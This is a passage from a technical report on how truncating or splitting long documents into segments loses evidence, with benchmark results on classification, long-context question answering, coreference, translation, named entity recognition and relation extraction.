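| Hyperpartisan | 845 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| 20 News | 551 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

On MIMIC-III, a hierarchical model that could take in 8,192 tokens scored 70.1, 14 points higher than using only the first 512 tokens. A larger model with medical training scored 71.1. On 20 News, where the average post nearly fits into 512 tokens, longer inputs made almost no difference. Dai and colleagues warn against drawing practical conclusions from Hyperpartisan, because its test set has only 65 articles and the results varied with the hardware.

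Part of the 14-point gap on MIMIC-III may have nothing to do with length. The long models in that comparison also used label-wise attention, which gives each diagnosis code its own weighted summary of the document instead of one summary for all codes. In separate tests, this addition was worth 1.1 points for Longformer and 1.8 for the hierarchical model, which would leave about 12 points for the extra text. Another of the paper's experiments supports this estimate. The researchers tested the same Longformer design with four input limits and nothing else changed:

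| Maximum tokens | Micro-F1 on MIMIC-III |
|---|---|
| 512 | 52.2 |
| 1,024 | 56.3 |
| 2,048 | 60.5 |
| 4,096 | 64.0 |

The gain from 512 to 4,096 tokens was 11.8 points.

The first 512 tokens are about 19% of an average discharge summary, yet they gave 80% of the F1 score of the 8,192-token model. That loss is substantial but much smaller than the basic formula suggests, although the formula doesn't apply exactly because F1 is not accuracy. A random 512 tokens gave 73% of the longer model's score, so the favourable position of the first 512 can't be the whole explanation. Discharge summaries probably mention important diagnoses several times, and one diagnosis often makes another more likely.

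On ECtHR, by contrast, a random 512 tokens beat the first 512 by 5.5 points. Most of the useful evidence in these cases must come after the opening, or be spread so widely that a sample from the whole text finds more of it. In both collections of long documents, choosing words by TF-IDF did slightly worse than keeping the beginning, perhaps because a rare word can be distinctive without being evidence for the label.

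Dai and colleagues also varied how the hierarchical model split the text, and found that the best segment length depended on the collection. On MIMIC-III, segments of 64 or 128 tokens scored about 68, compared with 66.7 for segments of 512. On ECtHR, segments of 512 tokens did better, scoring 81.7 compared with 79.7 for segments of 64. Letting each segment share a quarter of its tokens with the previous one added between 0.5 and 0.8 points on MIMIC-III. On ECtHR, this overlap added up to 0.8 points for short segments but lowered the score by 0.3 for segments of 512.

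With a limit of 4,096 tokens, splitting at paragraph boundaries instead of at fixed intervals lowered the score from 68.5 to 62.9 on MIMIC-III and from 81.2 to 80.1 on ECtHR. One reason is that the software pads short paragraphs with blank tokens to make all segments the same length, which leaves less room for text. Doubling the limit to 8,192 tokens closed the gap on ECtHR but raised the MIMIC-III score only to 66.0.

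For predicting diagnosis codes, having the text in the input seems to have mattered more than comparing distant parts of it directly. Longformer saves computation by comparing most tokens only with their neighbours. Cutting this neighbourhood from 512 tokens to 32 lowered the score on MIMIC-III by only 0.6 points, though one special token still connected the whole document. Dai and colleagues recommend models with longer inputs for collections whose documents average around 2,000 tokens or more.

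These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so their scores are relevant mainly to the many systems that still use 512-token encoders.

### Cutting the same text in two ways

Newer generative models lose evidence to truncation in the same way. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on prompts shortened to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length. A blind method removed the middle of the prompt, whatever it contained, while a selective method removed only text that the answer didn't depend on. Each model answered the same questions under both methods.

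The first of two main tests, BABILong, hides simple facts about people, places and objects in passages from books. A question might ask where Mary is, and the answer is always one of six places. GPT-5.5's scores on 240 questions were:

| Text kept | Score after blind cut | Samples with every fact left after blind cut | Score after selective cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.921 | 100% | 0.933 |
| 75% | 0.700 | 7.9% | 0.925 |
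| 50% | 0.537 | 2.1% | 0.904 |
| 25% | 0.308 | 0.8% | 0.950 |

The two full-text scores differ slightly, apparently because each method had its own run. Cutting the text blindly to a quarter of its length lowered GPT-5.5's score by two-thirds, while cutting it selectively to the same length did not lower the score.

A score of 0.308 may look surprisingly high when all the facts survived in only 0.8% of the samples, or about two of the 240. But that percentage counts every fact in the story, and a question about Mary may not depend on what John did. The model can also guess one of the six places. If it always guessed when it lacked the evidence, g would be 1/6, and the formula would give:

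s = (0.308 − 0.167) / (0.921 − 0.167) ≈ 0.19

The necessary facts would then have survived in about 19% of the samples. Those samples would contribute about 0.17 to the score, and lucky guesses would contribute the other 0.14. If the model never guessed, the facts would have to have survived in about 33% of the samples. The true figure could lie between the two, although the remaining facts may also have helped the model rule out some places. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.058 after the same cut, well below one in six, so it can't have named a random place every time.

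The number of facts a question depends on also mattered, as the formula predicts. In stories without any book text, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 1.000 to 0.400 on questions that depend on one fact, and from 0.900 to 0.100 on questions that depend on two. Each score comes from only 20 questions.

In the second main test, GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of connections between points in a network and must find which points can be reached in a certain number of steps. Arjmandi also used MRCR v2, in which the user makes the same request several times in a long conversation and the model must reproduce one particular reply. The table shows how scores changed when only 25% of the text remained.

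| Test | Model | Blind cut | Selective cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong (240 samples) | Haiku 4.5 | −0.138 | +0.083 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | −0.175 | +0.104 |
| | Opus 4.7 | −0.433 | +0.008 |
| | GPT-5.5 | −0.613 | +0.017 |
| GraphWalks (50 samples) | Haiku 4.5 | −0.352 | +0.083 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | −0.427 | 0.000 |
| | Opus 4.7 | −0.407 | −0.041 |
| | GPT-5.5 | −0.397 | +0.040 |
| MRCR v2 (50 samples) | Haiku 4.5 | −0.088 | +0.198 |
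| | Sonnet 4.6 | −0.655 | −0.112 |
| | Opus 4.7 | −0.565 | −0.060 |

On BABILong, models that were more accurate with the full text lost more accuracy from the blind cut. Haiku and Sonnet became more accurate after the selective cut, which suggests that irrelevant text can itself reduce accuracy.

MRCR v2 is close to the formula's simplest case, because the target is one exchange somewhere in a long conversation. The blind cut kept this exchange in 74% of samples when 75% of the text remained, 52% when half remained, and 26% when a quarter remained, which almost equals L/N. In GraphWalks, the remaining connections were enough to work out the full answer in 38%, 24% and 26% of samples at the same three levels, although models could also earn partial credit.

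MRCR v2 also produced the one exception to the main result. Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.112, a statistically significant drop, even when Arjmandi kept all the repeated requests and their replies. Arjmandi suggests that the model had used other, seemingly irrelevant parts of the conversation as context.

In a fourth test, Oolong, the model has to find the most or least frequent label in a long list. Every item affects the count, so Arjmandi recalculated the right answer from the items that remained. With 110 samples per model, neither method changed the scores significantly, but this shows only that the models could still count a shorter list. When a blind cut left a quarter of the text, the recalculated answer matched the original in 73% of samples, compared with 94% for uncut text. In the other 27%, a model that counted the shortened list perfectly would have given the wrong answer for the full list.

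The comparison favors the selective method because a quarter of the BABILong samples contained no book text, so it had almost nothing to remove from them. The longest samples, with 32,000 tokens, are a fairer test. On questions that depend on one fact, Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.30 after the blind cut and from 1.00 to 0.95 after the selective one.

The selective method also relied on knowing how each test was built, for instance that every fact in BABILong uses one of four names. Nobody knows such things about an unfamiliar contract, so the result is best treated as an upper limit for software that tries to pick out the relevant passages. The TF-IDF results on hospital records show how far a simple method can fall short of that limit. All of the tests are artificial and in English, and they are typically 7,000 to 68,000 tokens long.

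### Reports, case law and software code

*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,934 questions based on real documents of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. The questions cover court cases, company reports, computer games and software code, and most answers depend on evidence from several places. One task is to compare the finances of different companies over several years.

When a document was too long for a model, He and colleagues removed its middle. To test the effect, they lowered the token limit for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its score fell by a third, from 24.16 with a limit of 128,000 tokens to 16.04 with a limit of 16,000, which removed much more of the middle. They conclude that models do use evidence from the middle of a document. Llama's score was already low at 128,000 tokens, which limited how far it could fall. The average document has about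 256,000 tokens, so a typical one lost half of its text even at the highest limit.

Choosing passages by their similarity to the question produced lower scores than removing the middle of the document. On a subset of 645 questions, Llama scored 26.25 with the middle removed, 24.69 with the 128 most similar segments of 512 tokens each, and 12.26 with only the top four segments.

The finance questions give a rough idea of how much accuracy a larger window can preserve. When the researchers supplied only the necessary figures and formulas, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 97.00 and GPT-4.1 averaged 93.25. When they supplied the company reports instead, DeepSeek-V3, with a window of 64,000 tokens, fell to 41.50, and GPT-4.1, with a window of about a million, fell to 70.75. GPT-4.1's loss of 22.5 points must come mostly from the difficulty of finding and combining figures in a long text. DeepSeek-V3 lost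 33 points more, and truncation is a likely reason, although the two models differ in other ways.

Truncation can distort comparisons between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cuts the ends off documents to fit each model's window, and acknowledges that this penalises models with shorter windows. A low score can mean that the model reasoned badly or that it never received the evidence.

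## What information is lost when a document is split into separate segments?

When software splits a document, the model can miss connections between passages in different segments. Researchers call this context fragmentation. *Transformer-XL* (Dai et al., 2019) introduced the term for segments that begin at an arbitrary point, which leaves the model too little context to predict the first few tokens. The paper also uses the term more broadly, for any case where splitting removes information the model needs for a prediction.

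### Self-attention within segments

Xiao and Zhu (2023), in *Introduction to Transformers*, describe a pattern called chunked attention, in which each token draws only on tokens in its own segment. Running a model separately on each segment has the same effect. In the formula for self-attention, it amounts to adding a matrix M to the scores before the softmax:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

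The attention mask M(i, j), which is added to the attention score, is 0 if tokens i and j are in the same segment and −∞ if they are not. Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly 0, so a token's new vector contains no information from other segments.

A document of 4,096 tokens has 4,096² = 16,777,216 token pairs. Splitting it into eight segments of 512 tokens leaves 262,144 pairs in each segment, or 2,097,152 in total, which is one eighth of the original number. In general, splitting a document into n equal segments keeps 1/n of its pairs.

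Adding layers does not restore the connections lost between segments, because the boundaries stay in the same place in every layer. In Longformer, by contrast, the neighbourhoods of different tokens overlap, so information can move a little further with each layer. *Blockwise Self-Attention for Long Document Understanding* (2019) describes a model that divides text into blocks but lets some of its attention heads connect one block with another. An ordinary model run on separate segments has no such link. BERT also numbers positions from the start of each segment, so its input doesn't show whether a segment came from the first page or the last.

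Dong and colleagues point out that nearby passages tend to be more closely related than distant ones, so many of the missing word pairs would have contributed little. But a boundary between two neighbouring words cuts them off from each other as completely as if they were at opposite ends of the document.

### How often a boundary separates two related passages

Suppose that two related words are d tokens apart, that each segment has L tokens, and that the boundaries fall at random. The earlier word is then equally likely to be at any of the L positions in its segment. The later word is in the same segment only if at least d tokens follow the earlier one, which is true of L − d positions. The chance that a boundary separates the two words is therefore:

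1 − (L − d)/L = d/L

This holds up to d = L. Beyond that distance, separation is certain.

| Distance in tokens | Segments of 512 tokens | Segments of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 128 | 25% | 3.1% |
| 256 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 512 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 24.4% |

If a report contains 100 pronouns, each 30 tokens after the name it refers to, splitting the report into 512-token segments will separate about six of them from that name. This is because the chance that a boundary falls between two tokens is the distance between them divided by the segment length. For two whole passages, the distance runs from the first token of the earlier passage to the last token of the later one. A boundary can also split a single passage. A 60-token clause has a 59/512 chance of being split, or about 12%.

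Splitting at the ends of paragraphs or sections separates fewer neighbouring sentences than this formula predicts, but it can't keep two passages together if they are further apart than a segment is long.

How splitting compares with truncation depends on how much evidence an answer needs. If the software keeps only the first 512 of 4,096 tokens, the formula (L/N)ᵏ gives a one in eight chance of keeping one short fact, and a one in 64 chance of keeping two unrelated facts. Splitting nearly always leaves a single fact intact in some segment. When an answer needs two facts, splitting also keeps both, but puts them in the same segment only one time in eight. Otherwise, the answer depends on what the software does with the results from each segment.

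### The edges of a segment

Tokens near a segment boundary lose the most nearby context. In an encoder model with 512-token segments, a token in the middle has about 255 tokens on each side, while the first token has none before it and the last has none after it. Only half the tokens have at least 128 tokens of context in both directions.

In a generative model, each token draws only on earlier ones, so splitting most affects the beginning of each segment, where tokens have almost no earlier text to draw on. In an unsplit document of 4,096 tokens, a token has an average of 2,047.5 earlier tokens available. Splitting the document into eight equal segments reduces that average to 255.5.

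### Five losses in one contract

A 4,096-token supply contract might call Delmont Dairy the Supplier and Harrow Foods the Buyer. A program splits the contract into eight segments and asks a model the same questions about each.

| What is missing | Text in one segment | Text elsewhere | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The referent of a pronoun | Segment 4 begins: "It must also pay for their storage." | Segment 3 ends with a sentence about the Supplier | The model assigns the cost to the Buyer |
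| A definition | Segment 2: the Buyer must pay within 30 days of the Delivery Date | Segment 1: the Delivery Date is the day the Buyer signs the delivery note | The model counts from the day the goods arrive |
| An exception | Segment 2: the Buyer must pay within 30 days | Segment 7: despite this, payment for chilled goods is due within 10 days | The model gives 30 days for chilled goods |
| Half of an inference | Segment 6: the Buyer may not end the contract in its first 18 months | Segment 1: the contract starts on 1 March 2026 | No segment yields the earliest end date, 1 September 2027 |
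| An overall count | Segment 5 names three subcontractors | Segments 3 and 8 name two each, with some repeats | The program adds them up to seven, although there are only four |

Some of these losses are easier to notice than others. A pronoun without a referent or a capitalised term without a definition leaves a visible gap, which a model may flag. The payment clause in segment 2, however, is a complete sentence with a definite answer, and nothing in the segment suggests that the answer is wrong for chilled goods. Lost exceptions are therefore probably the most dangerous of the five losses. They are also a realistic worry, because legal documents often refer from one section to another, as *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) notes.

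A boundary can also separate a number in a table from its column heading, or a variable in a program from the line that defines it.

Splitting a document loses more information when its parts are closely connected. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Long Documents Matter?* that some long documents have many dependencies between distant passages, while others consist largely of passages that make sense on their own. Their selection method uses a language model to predict each token twice, once with a long context and once with a short one. A token counts as "key" if the long context makes it much more predictable and the resulting probability is high enough. They selected documents in which more than 5% of the scored tokens were key.

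The researchers used this method to choose training texts. A small model trained on the selected documents scored 81.3 on RULER, a set of long-context tests, while one trained on randomly chosen long documents scored 78.0. The researchers did not use the method to predict the damage from splitting, but a high share of key tokens would be a reasonable warning sign.

### Which computations survive splitting

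Large databases often store a table in parts on several machines, so database engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. *Data Cube*, a 1990s paper, divides calculations into three classes according to how much information they need from each part.

| Class | Examples | What each part passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Count, sum, minimum, maximum | One number |
| Algebraic | Average, standard deviation, the N largest values | A fixed number of values |
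| Holistic | Median, most frequent value, rank | An amount with no fixed limit |

A program can find the largest payment in a contract by taking the largest from each segment and then the largest of those. The same approach can give the wrong answer for an average. If one segment lists payments of 100, 200 and 300 euros and another lists a single payment of 1,000 euros, averaging the segment averages of 200 and 1,000 gives 600, but the true average is 400. The program can calculate the correct average from each segment's total and number of payments.

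The median of all the numbers in a document can't be reliably calculated from the medians of its segments. For example, if three segments contain the values 1, 2, 9; 3, 4, 20; and 5, 6, 7, their medians are 2, 4 and 6. The median of those medians is 4, but the median of all nine values is 5. To guarantee the exact median for any set of numbers, far more than one value must be kept from each segment, and the amount grows with the length of the document.

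Counting different subcontractors has the same difficulty, since the program must keep every name from each segment to remove the repeats. Finding contradictions is harder. If a contract has 80 obligations, with ten in each of its eight segments, 3,160 pairs might conflict, and only 360 of them are within a single segment. To check the other 2,800, a program needs the content of all 80 obligations, including their conditions and exceptions, which may amount to most of the contract.

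Even a simple calculation fails if the instructions for each segment are wrong. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. The model must return the two smallest numbers from each segment. Suppose one segment contains 3 and 5 and another contains 8 and 9. If the model returns only the smallest number from each, the program receives 3 and 8 and chooses 8 instead of 5.

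### Facts that form a chain

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied how much information must pass between copies of a model when each copy holds one part of the input. They proved results for three tasks:

- **Looking up one fact.** The copy that has the fact reports it. The amount of communication stays constant, however many copies there are.
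- **Tracking a state.** An example is working out whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. Each copy reports "odd" or "even" for its own part, so communication grows with the number of copies.
- **Following a chain of facts.** In the worst case, communication grows with the number of links in the chain.

Software that queries each segment only once can miss an answer that depends on a chain of facts in different segments. Suppose the question is "Who is the boss of George's friend?" One segment includes the fact that Mary is George's friend, and another includes the fact that Paula is Mary's boss. The second segment doesn't mention George, so a model that processes it alone has no reason to report that Paula is Mary's boss. The software needs to query every segment again to find Mary's boss.

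The proofs use a simplified transformer in which self-attention selects only the highest-scoring token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B. Asking in rounds generally worked better than a majority vote among copies that each had the full input, especially on longer chains. On the shortest chains, which had four links, the vote sometimes did better, possibly because each extra round adds another chance of a mistake.

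### Losses from splitting and errors in merging

After the model has processed every segment, another step must merge the results. It may be a simple rule or another run of a language model. A wrong final answer can come from the split, from a mistake about one segment, or from the merging. Xu and colleagues separate these causes by writing the share of a perfect score that a system keeps as a product:

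ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

The task term is the share of a perfect score that the system could reach with ideal merging and ideal results from every segment. The merging term is the fraction of that share left after the real merging step, and the model term is the fraction left after mistakes in processing the segments. If these terms are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, multiplying them gives 68% of a perfect score. Perfect merging would raise this to 76%. With a perfect model as well, the system would reach 80%, and it couldn't exceed that unless the segments passed on different information.

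Splitting a document can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task. When Xu and colleagues divided 128,000-token inputs into 1,000-token segments, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy at looking up a value rose from 15% to 99%, because short inputs were much easier for it. Its accuracy at naming a masked character in a script fell from 18% to 4%, because the clues were spread across many conversations.

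To find the cause of an error, a developer can write the correct result for each segment by hand and run only the merging step. If the answer is still wrong, either the merging step is at fault or the format required for the results leaves out something essential. In the contract, segment 2 might return "30 days" and segment 7 "10 days", and no merging step can reliably choose between them. If segment 7 instead returns "10 days for chilled goods, overriding the general rule", the conflict disappears. But merging can't recover evidence that is missing from every segment's result, as *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) also notes.

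Confidence scores are a poor way to choose between conflicting answers from different segments, because the model scores each segment separately. Suppose a model scores three possible answers in each segment and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. In the segment that contains the evidence, the scores are 6, 5 and 5, so the correct answer gets a probability of 58%. In a segment with no evidence, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, so a wrong answer gets 79%. A program that picks the highest probability will choose the wrong answer, even though that answer scored only 2 before softmax and the correct one scored 6.

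Generative models' ratings of their own confidence are also hard to compare across segments. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried to make them comparable by giving the model the same scoring examples for every segment. It also had the model return the relevant facts and its reasoning with each answer, or "NO INFORMATION" if a segment contained nothing relevant. Removing both measures lowered the average score on English-language tasks by 15.3 points and the score for finding numbers by 35.4, but lowered retrieval scores by only 2.4. Much of the damage attributed to splitting may therefore come from what the model reports from each segment and how the software merges those reports.

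Combining the results from separate segments can cause further errors. In the contract, "Coldline Transport Ltd" in one segment and "Coldline" in another might refer to the same subcontractor, but a program that compares names exactly will count two. If the software simply joins the texts that the model wrote for each segment, the combined text may be repetitive, as Dong and colleagues note. With enough segments, the results can also exceed the window. At 200 tokens per result, 6,000 segments produce 1.2 million tokens, too many for a million-token model to merge at once.

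### How splitting can train a model to invent answers

Splitting can also cause problems during training. *Doc2Dict* (Townsend, Ito-Fisher and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to turn documents such as contracts and charity reports into database records. The training data paired each document with its record but did not show where in the document each value came from.

Splitting a long document for training and pairing every segment with the full record leaves most segments without the evidence for most of the record's values. Townsend and colleagues explain that training on such pairs rewards "likely output sequences not relevant to the input".

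Suppose that 40% of the contracts in the training data are under New York law, the most common. Each contract is split into eight segments, and only one contains the clause about governing law. The other seven are still labelled with the contract's law, so the model never learns to answer "not stated". The lower the probability the model gives the labelled law, the more training penalises it. When a segment has no clues, the model therefore does best by matching the overall frequencies, with 40% for New York. If it must give a single answer from such a segment, it will choose New York and be wrong for 60% of contracts.

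This problem does not affect models that label words in the text, provided that people have marked the correct words in the training documents. A segment without a governing-law clause then has no words to label and is still a correct training example.

Townsend and colleagues avoided the mismatch by encoding segments of 512 tokens separately and letting the part of the model that writes the output draw on up to 64 segments (about 32,000 tokens) at once. About 6.5% of the charity documents were still too long, and the software truncated them, so the model may have had to produce some values without evidence. In a sample of the model's errors, the researchers found that it had extended the town name "Sutton" to the plausible but invented "Sutton-upon-Thames". They attribute this kind of error to text generation in general, so it doesn't prove that splitting caused damage.

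The same mismatch can occur when a language model first learns from large collections of text. Developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, which splits even documents that would have fitted whole. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news report about an earthquake, followed by a summary that dates the earthquake to "Monday morning". If the report's date is in the previous sequence, the model learns to write a detail that nothing in its context supports.

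They also use a small mathematical model to show that such training can teach a model to give its context too little weight. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later token matches it with probability p. A model trained on complete sequences learns this rule. A second model is trained on sequences in which the first token is always separated from the later ones, so it learns only how the later tokens relate to each other. Two later tokens agree if both match the first token or both differ from it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 0.82 when p = 0.9. Given a complete sequence, this model therefore assigns an 82% probability to the second token matching the first, although the correct figure is 90%.

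Ding and colleagues then trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on sequences that kept documents whole whenever they fitted. Compared with models trained in the usual way, these models produced up to 58.3% fewer statements that contradicted the text they were given or were unsupported by it.

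## How much does splitting hurt tasks that need the whole document?

Splitting hurts most when a task depends on passages that are far apart, and the document's total length matters less. On hospital records, Dai and colleagues got slightly better results from shorter segments, probably because a single passage can be enough to identify a diagnosis. Tracking a character through a novel, by contrast, means connecting passages hundreds of pages apart.

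### Pronouns, names and descriptions

Coreference resolution is the task of finding the expressions in a text that refer to things, known as mentions, and grouping those that refer to the same thing. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that refers to one man as "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he".

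*BERT for Coreference Resolution* (Joshi, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of BERT on OntoNotes, a collection of English news, conversations and other texts. The program ran BERT on each segment separately, then compared mentions from the whole document. It could link a pronoun to a name in another segment, but the pronoun's vector contained no information from that segment.

The table shows results for the larger version of BERT. "Spread" is the average number of tokens between the first and last mention in a group. The F1 is an average of three versions of the score, as is usual in coreference research.

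| Tokens in document | Documents | Spread | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 | 48 | 37 | 84.5 |
| 128–256 | 54 | 72 | 83.0 |
| 256–512 | 74 | 110 | 80.0 |
| 512–768 | 64 | 155 | 80.2 |
| 768–1,152 | 61 | 198 | 76.2 |
| Over 1,152 | 42 | 256 | 72.8 |

F1 was 11.7 points lower for the longest documents than for the shortest, but splitting can't account for the whole difference. The best segment length for this model was 384 tokens, so every document in the first two rows fitted into one segment, and F1 still fell by 1.5 points between them. Longer documents have larger and more scattered groups of mentions, which are harder to put together even without segment boundaries. The researchers also trained this model on at most three segments per document, or 1,152 tokens, so the documents in the last row were longer than anything it had processed in training.

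Segment boundaries don't appear to have been the main problem, because longer segments helped little. F1 rose only from 76.6 with 128-token segments to 77.3 with 384-token segments, then fell to 73.6 with 512. Overlap didn't help either. The larger BERT scored 76.1 on the test set when each segment shared half its tokens with the next, compared with 76.9 for separate segments. Joshi and colleagues suggest that BERT used long segments poorly because most of its original training was on short ones. SpanBERT, a related model with a different training method, scored 79.6 with separate segments, so better training helped more than overlap did.

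### Characters in whole novels

OntoNotes documents are only a page or two long. Martinelli and colleagues (2025) built a test from whole books in *BookCoref*. They marked every mention of the characters in *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and added *Animal Farm*, which other researchers had already marked the same way. The three books average about 76,000 tokens, and two mentions of the same character are on average about 35,000 tokens apart. They tested three systems on the complete books and on the same books cut into separate texts of 1,500 tokens.

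| System | F1 on complete books | F1 on 1,500-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| Longdoc | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| Dual cache | 52.5 | 77.3 |
| Maverick, adapted for long texts | 61.0 | 82.2 |

The scoring in the second test treats each short text as a complete document, so a system never has to link Elizabeth Bennet in the first chapter to Elizabeth Bennet in the last. These figures therefore do not mean that splitting a book improves accuracy.

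An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a book mentions one character 100 times, with ten mentions in each of ten segments. A program groups the mentions perfectly within each segment but never connects the groups. Scored segment by segment, it gets 100%. On the whole book, the three versions of F1 give very different results:

- **MUC** counts links. Joining 100 mentions takes 99 links, and the program has made 90 of them, so its F1 is 95.2%.
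- **B³** checks how much of the character's full group appears alongside each mention. Here it is 10 out of 100, which gives an F1 of 18.2%.
- **CEAF** matches the character with only one of the program's ten groups and counts the other nine as errors. The F1 is 3.3%.

The average is 38.9%, for exactly the same output that scored 100% in segments.

The real scores are similar. Maverick's MUC score was 92.7 on short texts and 94.3 on complete books, but its CEAF score dropped from 71.9 to 33.4. It found most of the links in a book but often failed to keep each character's mentions in a single group. This is a serious error for software that lists everything a character does, or every statement about one company in a contract.

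*BookCoref* also describes a way to process books in segments without losing track of the characters. The software links explicit mentions such as "Miss Bennet" to a list of the characters' names, and a language model checks each link. A coreference program adds pronouns and descriptions within segments of up to 1,500 words. The software then merges all groups of mentions that have the same name.

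This method scored 77.7 on the three books, compared with 67.0 for the best system that processed them whole. The other systems had no list of characters, so the comparison isn't even, but it shows that a shared list can replace much of the lost context. The method fails when a segment never names a character. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, "his sister" refers to Georgiana Darcy, whose name appears only in another segment. A second pass over ten segments at a time recovered this link and raised the overall score to 80.5. The software then found 89.8% of character mentions, up from 80.4%, but the share of its links that were correct fell from 90.3% to 83.2%.

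*xCoRe* (Martinelli, Gatti and Navigli) treats the segments of a long text like separate documents about the same people, so one system can handle both long texts and sets of related documents.

### Long documents without distant connections

Novák and colleagues organised a coreference competition in 2026 with 27 collections in 19 languages. They measured each entity's range, the number of words between its first and last mention, because a long document doesn't always contain long-range connections. Documents in their Ancient Greek collection average about 3,400 words, but 95% of the entities have a range of 290 words or less, partly because the annotators linked mentions only within 13 sentences. Documents in LitBank, a collection of English fiction, average 2,100 words, but 95% of the entities have a range of up to 1,939 words. By this measure, splitting could break far more links in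 LitBank, even though its documents are shorter.

Two systems in the competition, LatticeNLP and UWB, used versions of the language model Gemma 3 and had nearly equal overall scores (74.3 and 73.8). But on the documents with the longest ranges, UWB's score fell by about 15 points while LatticeNLP's stayed about the same.

UWB's developers used a sliding window on only four collections, to save computation. Averaging the published scores separately for these four shows where the systems differed:

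| Collections | UWB | LatticeNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Four on which UWB used a sliding window | 62.4 | 72.7 |
| Other 23 | 75.8 | 74.6 |

The four include the three collections with the longest ranges, so the table can't separate the effect of the window from the difficulty of the texts. Splitting alone isn't a sufficient explanation, because LatticeNLP stayed accurate at long range while working through every document six sentences at a time. Its software checked the labels it had produced and passed them to the next step. The competition's winner, CorPipe, scored 77.1 and also stayed accurate at long range, although it takes in at most 2,560 tokens at once. The information a system carries from one segment to the next may matter more than the size of the segments.

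### Translation

Translation software depends on coreference too. To translate "The contract expires in May. It cannot be renewed" into German, the software needs to know what "it" refers to. The German word for contract, *Vertrag*, is masculine, so the pronoun should be *er*. If the second sentence is in a new segment, the software has to guess between *er*, *sie* and *es*.

The noun is often in the previous sentence, and a segment of several paragraphs will usually include both. Keeping terms consistent is harder, because a term can reappear a hundred pages later. German has at least two common words for "supplier", *Lieferant* and *Anbieter*, and a contract that switches between them may appear to describe two companies. A glossary sent with every segment can prevent this, much as the list of characters helped with novels.

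### Named entities

Named entity recognition finds names in a text and labels each one as a person, place, organisation or other type. The sentence containing a name is usually enough to label it. *Transformer-Based Named Entity Recognition with Combined Data Representation* (Marcińczuk, 2024) gives an exception. In "Mark works in Xax", the invented name could be a company or a place, but a later sentence, "He loves this city", shows that it is a place.

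To measure how often such context matters, Marcińczuk trained models on single sentences, groups of sentences, and sentences with their surrounding text, all with a maximum input of 256 tokens. The table compares the same trained model's F1 scores on sentences alone and on sentences with the text around them, averaged over five training runs.

| Collection | Sentence alone | With surrounding text | Gain |
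|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (English) | 92.18 | 93.69 | 1.51 |
| GermEval 2014 (German) | 87.80 | 88.04 | 0.24 |
| CNEC 2.0 (Czech) | 83.79 | 83.82 | 0.03 |
| KPWr (Polish) | 77.89 | 79.45 | 1.56 |
| NKJP (Polish, development data) | 92.63 | 92.78 | 0.15 |

Including surrounding text raised scores by at most 1.6 points. The gain was largest for KPWr, which has 82 types of name, and for the English news articles of CoNLL.

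A mismatch between training and test input lowered scores far more than missing context did. Models that Marcińczuk trained only on sentences with surrounding text scored 96.79 on CoNLL's development data when given the same kind of input, but 67.42 when given single sentences. Models trained on single sentences scored 96.27 on them, so missing context explains very little of the drop. The mismatched scores also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points. A developer who changes the segment length after training could therefore blame lost context for errors that come from an unfamiliar input format.

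*Named Entity Recognition using Sliding Window Approach* (2026) tested how well a model trained on Marathi sentences labels named entities in longer texts. The software split the texts into windows of 20 to 80 tokens, each sharing a quarter of its tokens with the next. Across 24 combinations of text and window size, F1 stayed between 0.879 and 0.890. The smallest windows usually did best, possibly because they were closest in length to the training sentences.

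This stability is weak evidence that splitting is harmless. The researchers made their long documents by repeating the same sentences up to ten times or by joining unrelated ones, so the distant text contained nothing that could help identify a name. They also write that overlapping windows work better than separate segments, which can cut a name in two, but they give no scores for separate segments.

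### Relations between entities

Relation extraction finds facts that connect two entities, such as which country a church is in. The two names are often in different sentences. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Three Sentences Are All You Need*, counted the sentences that contained the evidence for each fact in DocRED, a collection of short documents averaging eight sentences:

| Evidence sentences | Share of relations |
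|---|---|
| None marked | 3.7% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 or more | 3.8% |

In samples of 100 relations from each of two biomedical collections, about two-thirds could be identified from a single sentence. Nearly half of the relations in DocRED required more than one sentence, so a program that processes each sentence separately will miss many of them.

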